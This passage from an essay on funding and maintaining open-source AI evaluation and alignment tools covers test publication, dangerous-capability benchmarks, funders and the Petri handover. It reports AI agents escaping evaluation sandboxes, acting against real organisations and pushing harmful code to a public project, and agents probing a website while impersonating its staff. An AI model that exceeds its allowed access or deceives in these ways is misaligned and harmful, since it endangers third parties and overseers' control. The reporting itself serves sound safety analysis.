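A test therefore becomes less reliable once the models being tested have been exposed to its answers, whereas OpenSSL's encryption code works just as well however many people read it. Evaluation frameworks are much like OpenSSL in this respect. Exposure to all of Inspect's code may make it easier for a model to recognise a test, but it doesn't give the model the answers.

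Publication spoils some tests of behaviour more slowly than it spoils questions with one right answer. Anthropic released *Petri* with 111 sample scenarios, which it used to test 14 models for deception, flattery, power-seeking and other misconduct. Each scenario is a short instruction to a model that improvises a conversation with the model being tested, so someone who has read the instruction doesn't know exactly what the tested model will face. A company could still train its model to behave well in those 111 situations, which would raise its scores whether or not its behaviour elsewhere improved.

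Anthropic published the tool anyway, arguing that no single organisation can check every way an AI system might fail. UK AISI had already used an early version to build tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much of what alignment researchers test can be public if they keep writing new scenarios, because a description of a model lying to its employer doesn't teach anyone how to hurt people.

### Tests that contain dangerous knowledge

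Tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon are harder to publish, because the questions may point towards dangerous knowledge and the answer key may contain it.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) was an early attempt to publish such a test safely. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI and a group of academics released it in 2024. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security cover knowledge close to the dangerous knowledge itself, and the developers removed items they considered too sensitive. Because WMDP was public, researchers anywhere could use it to develop methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and could compare their results. But a model can know the related facts without being able to do the dangerous thing, so a high score is only weak evidence of danger.

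Developers withheld more as their tests moved towards practical skills. In 2025 SecureBio, another nonprofit, introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. It offered the questions to AI developers but did not post them publicly. OpenAI and Anthropic's reports on their new models that year also included scores on biological tests whose questions outsiders could not see.

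Scale AI, which helped publish WMDP, has since built a test that it keeps private. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the test, DualChem, which Scale developed with US CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, now renamed CAISSI. DualChem's 600 chemistry questions are dual-use, meaning that the knowledge can serve both good and harmful ends. Scale tested roughly 30 models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dual-use.

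Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company withholds the questions because of contamination rather than danger. Models become too well adapted to tests that circulate widely. If a test is private only for this reason, it can be published once it is retired, perhaps because every new model gets nearly full marks, and outsiders can then check the old results. But a test with dangerous contents may have to stay private for good.

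Companies can also filter the training data so that a model never learns the dangerous material. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight models of proteins and removed little else, but that further training might undo it. Filtering does not remove the need for private tests, because checking that a model lacks the dangerous knowledge requires questions about it.

### Tests that do harm when somebody runs them

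Someone who repairs an encryption library can test the repair on a laptop, and the worst likely result is that it doesn't work. Evaluating an AI agent, a model that can use a computer by itself over many steps, is riskier because an agent given a goal and tools may pursue the goal in ways nobody intended. Evaluators therefore run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents away from other systems.

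Several sandboxes failed in 2026. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained access to real organisations' systems. The environment belonged to Irregular, a private testing firm. A faulty configuration had left it connected to the internet, although Claude's instructions said it had no access. An older model realised it had reached real systems and carried on. A newer one noticed it seemed to be on the real internet but convinced itself it was still in a simulation. The newest, a research prototype, stopped on its own, though Anthropic thought even this model had gone too far.

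OpenAI disclosed a similar incident in an environment run by Irregular. In a separate case, agents in one of OpenAI's own tests escaped through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in the security trade publication SC Media, warns against treating a misconfigured environment and an escape as the same failure.

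UK AISI's incident in July 2026 differed from the others because the institute had given its agents internet access on purpose. It had also switched off some of the models' safety filters to find out what the models could do. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public open-source project, and a human maintainer rejected it. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm but warned that it could not say how often such behaviour would occur under other conditions. It admitted that no technical barrier had prevented the worst outcomes, which in several cases were only narrowly avoided.

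Tests that don't measure hacking ability can pose the same danger. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in October in which agents from an outside company's alignment evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff. The agents did not access any private data.

Secrecy would not have prevented any of these incidents, since professionals were running the tests. Irregular's customers would probably have been safer if more people had been able to inspect its setup. SC Media reports that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one fault in a single scenario. Several of the best-funded AI companies can therefore depend on the same faulty component without knowing it, much as websites depended on OpenSSL. The customers could not look for the fault in advance because the environment wasn't theirs. Open code gives users the chance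 to look, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find a fault. OpenSSL's Heartbleed bug was in public code for at least two years before it was found.

These risks limit who can help with maintenance. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, tells organisations to restrict what agents can do, use passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearse emergency shutdowns. It warns them not to rely only on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards. A government laboratory can follow this advice, but a volunteer checking a repair to one agent test over a weekend is unlikely to, and the project's maintainers may reasonably prefer that the volunteer not run the test at all.

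Publishing better isolation software makes this easier. UK AISI released its sandboxing toolkit in August 2025, and a small group can use it instead of building its own. The toolkit still has to keep up with agents that are getting better at understanding their surroundings. In an experiment UK AISI described in April 2026, an agent inside one of its sandboxes identified the institute by name and worked out a timeline of some of its research, despite the staff's initial countermeasures.

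After the July incident, the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute has tightened its controls on internet access, has begun monitoring tests as they run, and can now resume most of its evaluations. Outsiders can't do this kind of maintenance by submitting code, because it requires people who watch the tests and have the authority to stop them.

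### An open framework with private tasks

Evaluators usually compromise by publishing the framework and keeping sensitive tasks private, as UK AISI does with Inspect. Anyone can download and modify the framework, and organizations can write their own tasks for it without publishing them. Fixes to the framework are available to all users, including those who keep their tasks private.

Inspect has benefited from this arrangement. By June 2026 it had more than 240 contributors, up from just over 50 in November 2024. Apollo Research tried it for three months and then retired its own internal framework. METR built an open-source platform on top of Inspect and contributes code to it. None of these organisations had to reveal any private tasks in return.

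On 18 June 2026 UK AISI went further and released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to five layers of the systems around Inspect: writing tests, isolating them, connecting to model providers, running experiments, and using supercomputers for the largest open-weight models. The institute described this as open-sourcing "parts of the research stack", with links to the code "where it exists". Even a complete release of all five layers would leave out the institute's own sensitive tests, because the layers are tools for running tests.

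Every website that uses OpenSSL combines public code with a private key, and nobody thinks this makes OpenSSL less open. An evaluator's private tasks could be compared to these keys, but they are harder to replace. A computer generates a key in a moment, and a website that loses one can replace it the same day. An expert has to write each task, which may contain mistakes and becomes outdated as models change. The private part of an evaluation therefore needs upkeep, which open-source methods can't provide.

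Private tasks get fewer reviewers. Three engineers examined every problem in SWE-bench Verified, and at least 82 of the 500 were still faulty. At the same rate, a private test of 600 questions would have about 98 faulty ones. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench thoroughly because it had the questions, the answers and the checks. An outsider who suspects a private test is unfair can see only the final score.

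Secret tests also have fewer people to maintain them. Suppose a collection of 300 tasks needs two hours of checking per task each year, or 600 hours in total. Forty volunteers could share that at 15 hours each. If the tasks are secret and only three staff members may see them, each must spend 200 hours, more than a tenth of a working year. Volunteers would not naturally choose this work either. When Abbas and colleagues select tests for Inspect Evals, they look for citations in other research and existing results to compare with, among other qualities. A private test has few citations, and nobody outside can reproduce its results.

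Private tools and tests are also harder to hand over to new maintainers. When Inspect Evals got a new maintainer in 2026, the code was already public, so the new team could read all of it before starting. If a government closed the institute that wrote a set of private tasks, the tasks would survive only if someone had already arranged to transfer them to people allowed to see them. An institute could guard against this loss by leaving a copy with a partner abroad, but the partner would still have to find staff who understand the tasks.

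Finally, outsiders can't independently replicate results from private tests. If one institute reports that a model completed 40% of its private tasks, and another reports 60% on its own private tasks, readers can't tell whether the gap comes from the tasks or the testing procedures. The institutes would usually settle this by running each other's tests. Governments can do something similar between themselves. In July 2026, UK AISI and US CAISI published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Outside researchers still have to trust the institutes, just as they have to rely on a company's permission to study its closed models.

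Better records would help. The SC Media commentary proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt", similar to the records companies keep when they update their software, and that contracts require testers to recheck old runs if they later discover a fault. An institute could also publish the number of tasks, the task writers' qualifications, the scores of human experts and a few harmless examples. Readers could then judge how carefully the institute had worked, though they still couldn't find a mistake in an unpublished question.

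### What security testers have always published

Security software offers the strongest counterargument. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. The testers' tools are as useful to criminals as to defenders, yet many are public. Gordon Lyon released Nmap, which finds the computers and services on a network, in 1997. H. D. Moore started Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks for testing whether a system is vulnerable, in 2003. The security company Rapid7 bought Metasploit in 2009 and still keeps the main framework open. Both tools are in daily use, and outsiders have contributed to them for decades.

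Keeping such tools private has a mixed record. Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that imitates a skilled attacker, is closed, and its makers screen buyers. Criminals have still used stolen copies for years, and in 2023 Microsoft and the program's owner, Fortra, went to court to take down servers running those copies. The restrictions have presumably deterred some attackers, but they have certainly kept honest testers without a budget from using or improving the program.

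Publishing an attack tool can be defensible for two reasons. Serious attackers often know the technique already, so publication mostly informs others, including defenders, and the defenders can act on what they learn. Researchers who find a flaw customarily tell the software's makers first and give them time to prepare a fix. OpenSSL's developers released their fix for Heartbleed on the day they announced the flaw. Once a fix is available, every user can install it and use a public tool to check that it worked.

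Both reasons apply well to evaluation frameworks and isolation software. Evaluators gain a great deal from Inspect, while someone who wants to misuse an AI model gains almost nothing, because the ability to do harm comes from the model and its tools. Tests based on old, repaired software flaws also fit the precedent, as do many tests of deception or power-seeking that use harmless scenarios.

The software security precedent for publishing fits chemical and biological tests badly because defenders can't respond in the same way. A software company can patch a billion devices within days, whereas a vaccine takes months at best and must be given to people one at a time. A company can also change a closed model quickly once somebody shows it gives dangerous answers, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The precedent doesn't support publishing a test that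 would teach attackers something new and be of little use to defenders.

The precedent also does not help with contamination. When a software maker studies Metasploit and closes the holes it exploits, the software becomes safer, as the testers wanted. But when a model learns the answers to a published test, its score improves and the weakness may remain. A test of dangerous knowledge can mislead in the opposite direction, because a model that has memorised the answers may look more capable than it is.

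Cyber evaluations of current models are the hardest to classify. The security precedent comes from their own field, but it assumes that a person decides when and where to use the tool. In the 2026 incidents, the agents chose some of the targets themselves. A task that seems harmless when published may become unsafe to run, because a stronger model may do something dangerous while trying to solve it. In its own testing, UK AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

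AI may also make partial publication less effective. An institute that describes its methods in a paper but withholds the code relies on the code being hard to rewrite. In October 2026, UK AISI published a test of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information, because the answer affects whether restricting access to such tools still works. If the agents can do this, developers who want to prevent misuse will also have to withhold part of the description, and outside researchers will have even less to check.

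## Money from a few foundations and governments

The fifth premise of the open-source argument is that many companies benefit and can pay. After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation got pledges from thirteen large companies. If any had refused, many other companies that relied on OpenSSL could have taken their place. Alignment tools have a few very rich corporate users, such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but hardly any others, because most companies, such as banks, have no reason to run an interpretability library. Foundations, wealthy individuals and governments appear to provide most of the money.

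### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, makes the biggest grants. It mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Epoch AI's *Support Us* page lists five grants from Coefficient Giving since March 2025, totaling $34.6 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The funder's largest AI safety grant so far, according to Manifund, was $160 million for Resolution, which had merged with Timaeus, a small interpretability group.

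The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made smaller grants, often covering an individual's living costs for a few months. EA Funds, the programme that ran LTFF until it closed in 2026, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. That nine-year total is about what Coefficient Giving has given one research institute in 19 months.

Britain has done more than any other government to pool money. UK AISI's Alignment Project started in July 2025 with a little over £15 million, and the total had reached £27 million (about $36 million) by the time the institute published *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Contributors include Canadian and Australian public bodies, charities such as Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. In the United States, NSF funds NDIF.

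Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint fund, the AI Safety Fund, with several philanthropists in late 2023. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published by the companies' own safety association, the Frontier Model Forum, puts the fund's size at over $10 million. Smaller sums come from Manifund's regrantors and from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth.

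| Funder | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, to Resolution alone | $160 million | by 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving, to Epoch AI alone | $34.6 million | March 2025 to October 2026 |
| UK AISI's Alignment Project | £27 million | since July 2025 |
| AI Safety Fund | over $10 million | since late 2023 |
| NSF, to NDIF | $9 million | 2024 to 2028 |
| Manifund's regrantors | $2 million | 2025 |
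| Founders Pledge, frontier AI grants | over $1 million | first half of 2026 |

Apart from the NSF grant, nearly all of this money is for AI safety in general, and only a small part reaches shared tools. The three projects UK AISI chose to illustrate the Alignment Project concern a new kind of AI system, the economics of incentives, and the mathematics of training. The eleven projects that the AI Safety Fund announced in 2025 appear from their titles to be new research or new tests.

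Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants that add up to about $1.16 million. One of them, for $63,000 (about 5% of the total), supports shared infrastructure in the sense used here. It went to the EvalEval Coalition, which wrote a common format for evaluation results so that researchers can compare scores from different laboratories. CAISI has adopted the format, and the grant pays for a public dashboard.

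LTFF's share was a little higher. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues list the grants it made from May 2023 to the spring of 2024. The grants whose descriptions mention interpretability software total about $450,000 on a generous count, less than a tenth of what the fund paid out. More than half of the $450,000 went to one anonymous recipient.

Nobody publishes a total for alignment tools, so the largest funder's share of all the money for them is unknown. For some individual budgets it can be worked out:

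- Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of LTFF's money in 2022.
- UK AISI was due to cover 59% of what Inspect Evals needed for the autumn of 2025.
- OpenAI's £5.6 million is 21% of the Alignment Project. It is the only contribution with a published figure, so the British government's share may well be larger.

Lists of donors can make funding look more varied than it is. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) presents the nonprofit FAR.AI as an example of diversified funding, and its funding is more diversified than most of the field's. Its five principal supporters are the AI Safety Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But Schmidt Sciences also gives to the AI Safety Fund, as does Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer who has supplied most of the Survival and Flourishing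 Fund's money. CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, began with a large grant from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Although five separate committees approved the money, losses to two or three fortunes would affect most of the five funders.

The size of a request can also make it hard to fund. Suppose an established library needs $120,000 a year for one maintainer. Manifund's regrantors typically give $5,000 to $50,000. According to Manifund, Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, rarely considers grants below $200,000. LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, but for new projects and organisations. The maintainer could apply for funding to build a new feature, or combine several small grants and write several reports.

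### TransformerLens's grants and its new maintainer

TransformerLens has relied on grants of this kind. In August 2023 LTFF gave its maintainer, Bryce Meyer, $50,000 to build and improve open-source interpretability tools. The fund usually offered about 70% of what a person could earn in industry. Duong, the Inspect contributor, estimated his forgone pay at $15,000 a month. At 70% of that, or $10,500 a month, $50,000 would last less than five months.

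In 2025 Meyer asked for much less on Manifund. He sought $10,000 for two months of his own work on what became version 3.0, and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. A total of $30,000 would keep him managing the library for the rest of the year. More than 500 public projects relied on the library at the time. Two Amazon GPU servers cost roughly $30,000 for ten days at list price.

Neel Nanda had suggested that Meyer apply and funded the first two months. He disclosed that he had created TransformerLens and that several of his projects would benefit, though he would not gain financially. He also gave the last $20,000 that Inspect Evals needed that year. His judgement was probably good in both cases, and few people know the field better. But two of its best-known tools relied on him for funding within a year, and he already had a job at Google DeepMind.

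Meyer later reported that full-time development had funding through the end of 2025. In February 2026 Jonah Larson took over as primary maintainer because Meyer needed to step back. Larson did not say why in his announcement, or who, if anyone, pays him. Given the dates, the money may have run out, but Meyer could equally have stepped back for personal reasons or a better offer.

The handover worked because Larson was already involved in the project. He was a software engineer with ten years' experience who had worked with Meyer at a previous company. He had followed the redesign since the summer of 2025 and contributed since the autumn, so he had several months to learn the code while its designer was still available. Version 3.0 came out about two months after he took charge. A funder can pay for an overlap like that, and it would be a better use of $30,000 than most, but somebody first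 has to find a person who wants the job, as TransformerLens did through an old colleague.

### One funder or ten

Suppose a tool has a single funder, who renews the grant each year with a probability of 80%. The chance that the funder renews five times running is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

Now suppose the tool has ten equal sponsors, each of whom also renews with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, and the tool can manage with any six. The chance that at least six renew in a given year is

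Σ (from *k* = 6 to 10) C(10, *k*) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.967,

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* sponsors out of ten. If the maintainers replace every lost sponsor before the next round, each year starts afresh with ten, and the chance of getting through all five years is 0.967⁵, or about 85%.

That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that sponsors are lost independently. Suppose that each year there is also a 10% chance of losing all ten at once, for example in a financial crash. The yearly chance of survival falls to 0.9 × 0.967 = 0.87, and the five-year chance to about 50%.

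Replacing sponsors who leave matters even more. Without replacements, each of the original ten has a 33% chance of remaining after five years, and the chance that at least six remain is only 7%. Ten sponsors who are never replaced are much worse than a single funder, because the tool needs at least six sponsors to renew each year rather than just the one funder.

| Arrangement | Chance of five years' funding |
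|---|---|
| One funder | 33% |
| One funder, with an even chance of replacing it in time | 59% |
| Ten sponsors, six needed, losses replaced yearly | 85% |
| The same, with a 10% yearly shock to all ten | 50% |
| Ten sponsors, six needed, no replacements | 7% |

The second row supports bridge funding. If a short grant gives the maintainers time to look for a new funder, and they find one in half of cases, the yearly chance of survival rises from 80% to 90%, and the chance of surviving five years is 0.9⁵, or 59%. That is a large gain for a few months' pay. Inspect Evals got a grant of roughly this kind in 2025.

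All the probabilities here are invented, and real sponsors are not equal. A popular open-source project still has an obvious advantage in the third row, because thousands of companies use it and it can ask many of them for support if it loses a sponsor. An alignment tool that loses funding from one sponsor may already have approached every other potential sponsor.

### What happened after FTX collapsed

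A shared shock of this kind happened in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and his colleagues had become major donors to work on the long-term future, including AI safety. Decrypt's *FTX Foundation Shutters Effective Altruism Fund as Key Execs Resign* reported that their philanthropic fund was winding down.

LTFF, one of the remaining funders, raised its standards at the end of 2022 because the field as a whole had less money. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, calculated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022. The fund had also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of applications that met the new standard. It was spending about $1 million a month in spring 2023, and on 3 July it had $992,871 in reserve.

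From January 2022 to April 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) accepted half of the applications it seriously considered, and over the next eleven months it accepted 24%. Its payments fell from about $760,000 a month to $490,000. FTX's collapse was one cause, but applications had also been rising for years and LTFF had cash problems of its own. The fund was also trying to depend less on Open Philanthropy, which offered to add two dollars for every dollar from small donors during the transition.

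A shock of this kind can be serious without removing every sponsor. When one large donor disappears, the projects it supported apply to the others, which all become more selective at the same time. In the ten-sponsor example, if each sponsor's chance of renewing drops from 80% to 60% for one year, the chance that at least six renew falls from 97% to 63%.

Meyer received his LTFF grant in August 2023, a month before the fund's standards peaked, which suggests the fund managers rated his work well. They then announced a somewhat higher bar for interpretability grants because other funders now supported the subject. That was reasonable for research, but the other funders might not also pay for the software the research depends on.

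The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed when money was plentiful. In *Closing the LTFF*, its outgoing head, Caleb Parikh, explained that he and the other managers had more valuable things to do with their time. Some of the grants he was keenest on, such as those to individuals or for-profit companies, were also legally complex and created risks for the charity that hosted the fund. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Longview was closing its Emerging Challenges Fund too. People who choose grants well often have other offers, so a funder can leave even when it still has money and confidence in the grantee.

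Government funding is vulnerable to changes in political support. UK AISI develops Inspect, has paid for much of Inspect Evals and runs the Alignment Project. Founders Pledge argues that political support for the institute has weakened under the present government, and gave $100,000 to a London think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, partly to defend it. Founders Pledge is raising money for that campaign, so it has reason to stress the danger, and UK AISI does not appear to be in decline, judging by its recent output. Even so, one unfavourable budget could affect three of the field's main sources of support at once.

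### Companies that pay for tests of themselves

The AI companies are the obvious candidates to take over the funding, since they use the tools and can afford to support them. But unlike OpenSSL's sponsors, they would be paying for tools that examine their own products. A bank that pays to maintain OpenSSL wants programmers to find every security hole, because the holes endanger the bank. An AI company that pays for a test of its own models also wants to know about faults, but it may prefer that the public not see a bad score.

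In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI commits $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, the £5.6 million counted above, and promises not to influence which projects UK AISI chooses. A separate charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps administer the grant. OpenAI says it is giving the money because AI companies have no special advantage in many kinds of research, and because outsiders should explore ideas that don't fit a company's plans.

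The arrangement protects individual decisions fairly well, because OpenAI has no vote on them. It protects the programme less well, because OpenAI supplied nearly half of the £12 million that the Alignment Project added after its launch and could decline to give again. UK AISI also tests OpenAI's models. The grant pays for outside research, not the institute's testers, but OpenAI's withdrawal would affect the people who run the programme.

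The AI Safety Fund lost the intermediary it needed to keep company money at arm's length. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, managed the fund at first. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was winding down, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the management directly. The Forum is the companies' own association, and it now runs a fund whose purposes include independent evaluation of the companies' models, though nobody seems to have planned this.

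Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported that Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit in January 2026 to promote outside audits of AI companies, which he thinks should not audit themselves. Companies can pay for outside audits without defeating that aim. Firms pay their own financial auditors, and investors still rely on the accounts. But the law requires financial audits, professional rules limit what auditors may do for their clients, and a firm that dismisses its auditor has to hire another, whereas a company can stop paying for an AI evaluation tool without replacing it.

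### Petri moves to Meridian Labs

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme developed Petri, which Anthropic released as open source in October 2025. UK AISI made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026, with version 3.0, Anthropic gave up ownership of the tool and handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that specialises in AI evaluation and is unrelated to the Meridian Institute.

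The new version also made Petri easier for outsiders to adapt. Users can now separately adjust the model that conducts the test and the setup of the model being tested. Petri also works with Bloom, another Anthropic tool, which examines one chosen behaviour in depth, while Petri looks for many.

Anthropic transferred Petri because it wanted the tool to be independent of any AI company, so that people inside and outside the industry would accept its results as neutral. An Anthropic program that ranked Claude above GPT would invite suspicion even if all its code were public. IT Brief New Zealand connected the transfer to a wider debate about who should control such tools.

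Anthropic compared the transfer to its earlier gift of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Linux Foundation. MCP is a common standard for connecting AI models to outside software and data. The comparison is sound in one respect, since in both cases the original owner had to give up control before competitors would trust the project. OpenAI's engineers, for example, would have been slow to maintain a program that Anthropic owned.

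The comparison is weaker on money. A company that builds products on MCP loses business if the standard breaks or a rival changes it to suit itself, so it has a reason to fund a neutral organization to maintain it. OpenAI and the payments company Block joined Anthropic in setting one up at the Linux Foundation. Neutrality made companies willing to use MCP, and using it gave them a reason to support it. Few companies would lose a customer if Petri broke. The groups with the strongest interest in it are the companies whose models it tests, government institutes, and grant-funded researchers. Heavy funding from the companies being tested is awkward, because Petri has to be neutral for outsiders to believe its results.

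Anthropic did not say in its announcement who would pay for Petri's upkeep at Meridian. The source of the money matters more than whose name is on the repository. If Anthropic pays, Meridian can make its own technical decisions but depends on the company for salaries. If Coefficient Giving pays, Petri becomes one of many projects that depend on that one foundation. Either arrangement would be worse than having several AI companies pay equal shares five years in advance, because then no company could withdraw money over a bad result before the next funding round.

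Meridian also works on Inspect and on Scout, a tool for analysing the records of AI tests. Having one group work on these related tools saves effort, because an engineer who knows Inspect can repair the parts of Petri that depend on it. But a funding gap at this small nonprofit could slow work on all three tools at laboratories and government institutes.

### Whether open source is any different

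Defenders of the analogy can reply that company funding for open source is concentrated too. One respondent accounted for about half of the labour value in the 2024 survey behind the $7.7 billion estimate. Engine Yard's cutbacks left several Ruby projects without their full-time maintainers almost at once. If open source survives despite relying on so few sponsors, alignment tools might too.

The reply is correct about individual projects, many of which have one sponsor and are no safer than TransformerLens. But it falls short on what happens after a sponsor leaves. Boysel and colleagues counted more than 21,000 organisations that contribute to open source, so a widely used project that loses one sponsor has many others to approach. This is the difference between the 85% and the 7% in the table, and it depends on how many possible sponsors exist outside the current list.

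Philanthropists can fund tools that no company would pay for because nobody uses them yet. In July 2023 Manifund's donors gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, which was then a sort of game about interpreting neural networks, and $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher. Neuronpedia became open-source interpretability infrastructure that Manifund says DeepMind and Anthropic now use. Bloom released SAE Lens, a library for finding interpretable features inside models, and later joined UK AISI.

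Manifund chose these examples for a fundraising post, and it presumably has failures it did not list. But the sums were tiny, and a company's purchasing department probably would not have approved either grant. Manifund names LTFF, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and an OpenAI grant programme among Neuronpedia's later donors, but neither of the two companies it names as users. This is ordinary free-riding. Donors pay for a tool that benefits its users, who then have no reason to start paying.

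Donors are also getting better at sharing costs. Up to three-quarters of LTFF's remaining money will go through Lightcone Commons, a joint grant round that is expected to give away $15 million to $25 million the first time. Evaluators rank the applications, and each donor decides which evaluators to trust and how much. If several donors want the same grant, they split it in proportion to what each is giving overall. For example, a donor with $10 million and another with $2 million, both wanting to pay a maintainer $120,000, would contribute $100,000 and $20,000. The users of Inspect Evals had no such rule for splitting costs in 2025, and an intermediate group in Olson's sense needs one. However, the named donors include Tallinn and Moskovitz, who were already funding the field.

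New money may come from the AI companies' founders and staff, whose shares have become extremely valuable. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI fortunes could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give to charity, with much of the early spending going to AI. Manifund reports that everyone expects Anthropic and OpenAI money soon, and *Find funding fast*, an advertisement for a start-up programme that Manifund co-organises, promises "vast torrents of funding". All three sources have something to gain from optimism. But even a thousandth of the lower figure would be $37 million, more than LTFF gave away in its lifetime.

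If that happens, EA Funds expects a shortage of organisations that can use the money instead of a shortage of money. Alignment tools would also need experienced engineers willing to maintain somebody else's library, and the companies that created the new fortunes are competing to hire them. LTFF's rule of offering 70% of industry pay becomes more expensive as industry pay keeps rising.

The new donors would also be less independent of each other than their number suggests. A hundred Anthropic employees who each support a different tool all hold shares in the same company, and they would probably cut their giving in the same month if its value halved. FTX's donors were in that position in 2022. An employee can remove most of that risk by giving away shares early, or by putting several years of donations into a fund that can only spend them gradually. Many employees would still be paying for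 tests of their employer's models. Manifund plans to ask staff at AI companies to contribute part of the money they distribute as regrantors, and it publishes the reasons for each grant, so readers can at least check who paid for what.

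## Research software and shared scientific facilities as closer comparisons

University researchers who write software know most of these problems well. A grant pays for the first version of a program, a few hundred specialists come to depend on it, and then the grant ends. OpenSSL and Linux, with their huge audiences and rich corporate users, are exceptions within open source, so an alignment tool can differ from both and still be a fairly typical open-source project.

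Libraries and test collections resemble academic research software, which scientists write for their own work and share with colleagues. Services like NDIF, which run large models for other people, are more like telescopes and supercomputing centres. Research software and shared facilities have both lasted for decades without much help from corporate sponsors, so how they have done so may be more useful to alignment researchers than the history of OpenSSL.

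### Software that scientists write for each other

A research grant usually lasts a few years and pays for new findings. Software is a means to those findings, and nobody is responsible for maintaining it after the grant ends. *Petabytes to Science* (2019), a set of recommendations by astronomers, criticised some grant programmes for not allowing spending on shared software and others for treating it as an afterthought, something for a graduate student to build while working on a thesis.

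Universities also give little credit for maintaining software. Hiring committees count papers, and repairing a five-year-old program rarely produces one. A researcher who could write four papers during a two-year contract, but spent a quarter of that time on maintenance, would finish with three, and the next employer probably wouldn't ask about the repairs. In *The state of the open source ecosystem*, Iacovou (2024) interviewed twelve people who work in open science, including engineers and funders, and described a pervasive habit of valuing software only once research papers cite it. This disadvantages the small libraries that other programs depend on, because scientists tend to cite only the program they ran.

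Many alignment researchers work outside universities, but their reputations, like those of academics, depend on new results. The maintainers of their tools are more tempted to leave, since AI companies will pay a good engineer far more than most universities would.

### What a workshop and a survey found

Ithaka S+R's *Sustaining Open Source Software in the Research Enterprise* (March 2026) reports on a one-day workshop about this problem. Ithaka S+R, a nonprofit that studies higher education, ran the workshop in August 2025 with the Apereo Foundation, which promotes open-source software in universities. Five groups of eight people spent the morning describing what goes wrong and the afternoon drafting mock grant proposals to fix it.

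The participants did not think an endless series of grants could sustain most research software, and wanted funders to pay for it from continuing budgets, as they do for buildings and utilities. Their suggestions included government budget lines, membership dues and endowments. An endowment that pays out 4% a year would need $3 million to employ one maintainer permanently at $120,000. That might suit a library that a science will need for decades. For an interpretability library that could be obsolete in four years, it would make more sense to endow a small team that moves from one tool to the next.

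The participants could not find a clear and compelling reason why a university should be the one to pay. They put more hope in governments, foundations and industry, but Ithaka S+R called most of their ideas for involving these groups highly aspirational. They also noted that new projects need investment to attract users, but no one will invest until they have users.

They also did not think all research software should survive. Cat Allman of the company Digital Science compared a program written for one person to a Q-tip, which nobody reuses. The right treatment for such code is to document it, archive it and stop maintaining it. Most small interpretability projects on GitHub are probably of this kind.

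Forty people who care enough about open source to spend a day on it can describe well how maintenance fails, but they can't show how often it does. *Individual context-free online community health indicators* (Yehudi, Goble and Jay, 2023) uses data collected to find out whether any single sign of activity on GitHub, such as the number of changes to the code or the time taken to deal with bug reports, could identify a project that would last. The researchers recruited through social media and mailing lists, and 38 project leaders, mostly from scientific software, completed the first survey. The leaders answered questions about money, staff and expectations at the start, middle and end of a year that began in mid-2021, while scripts collected the activity data from GitHub.

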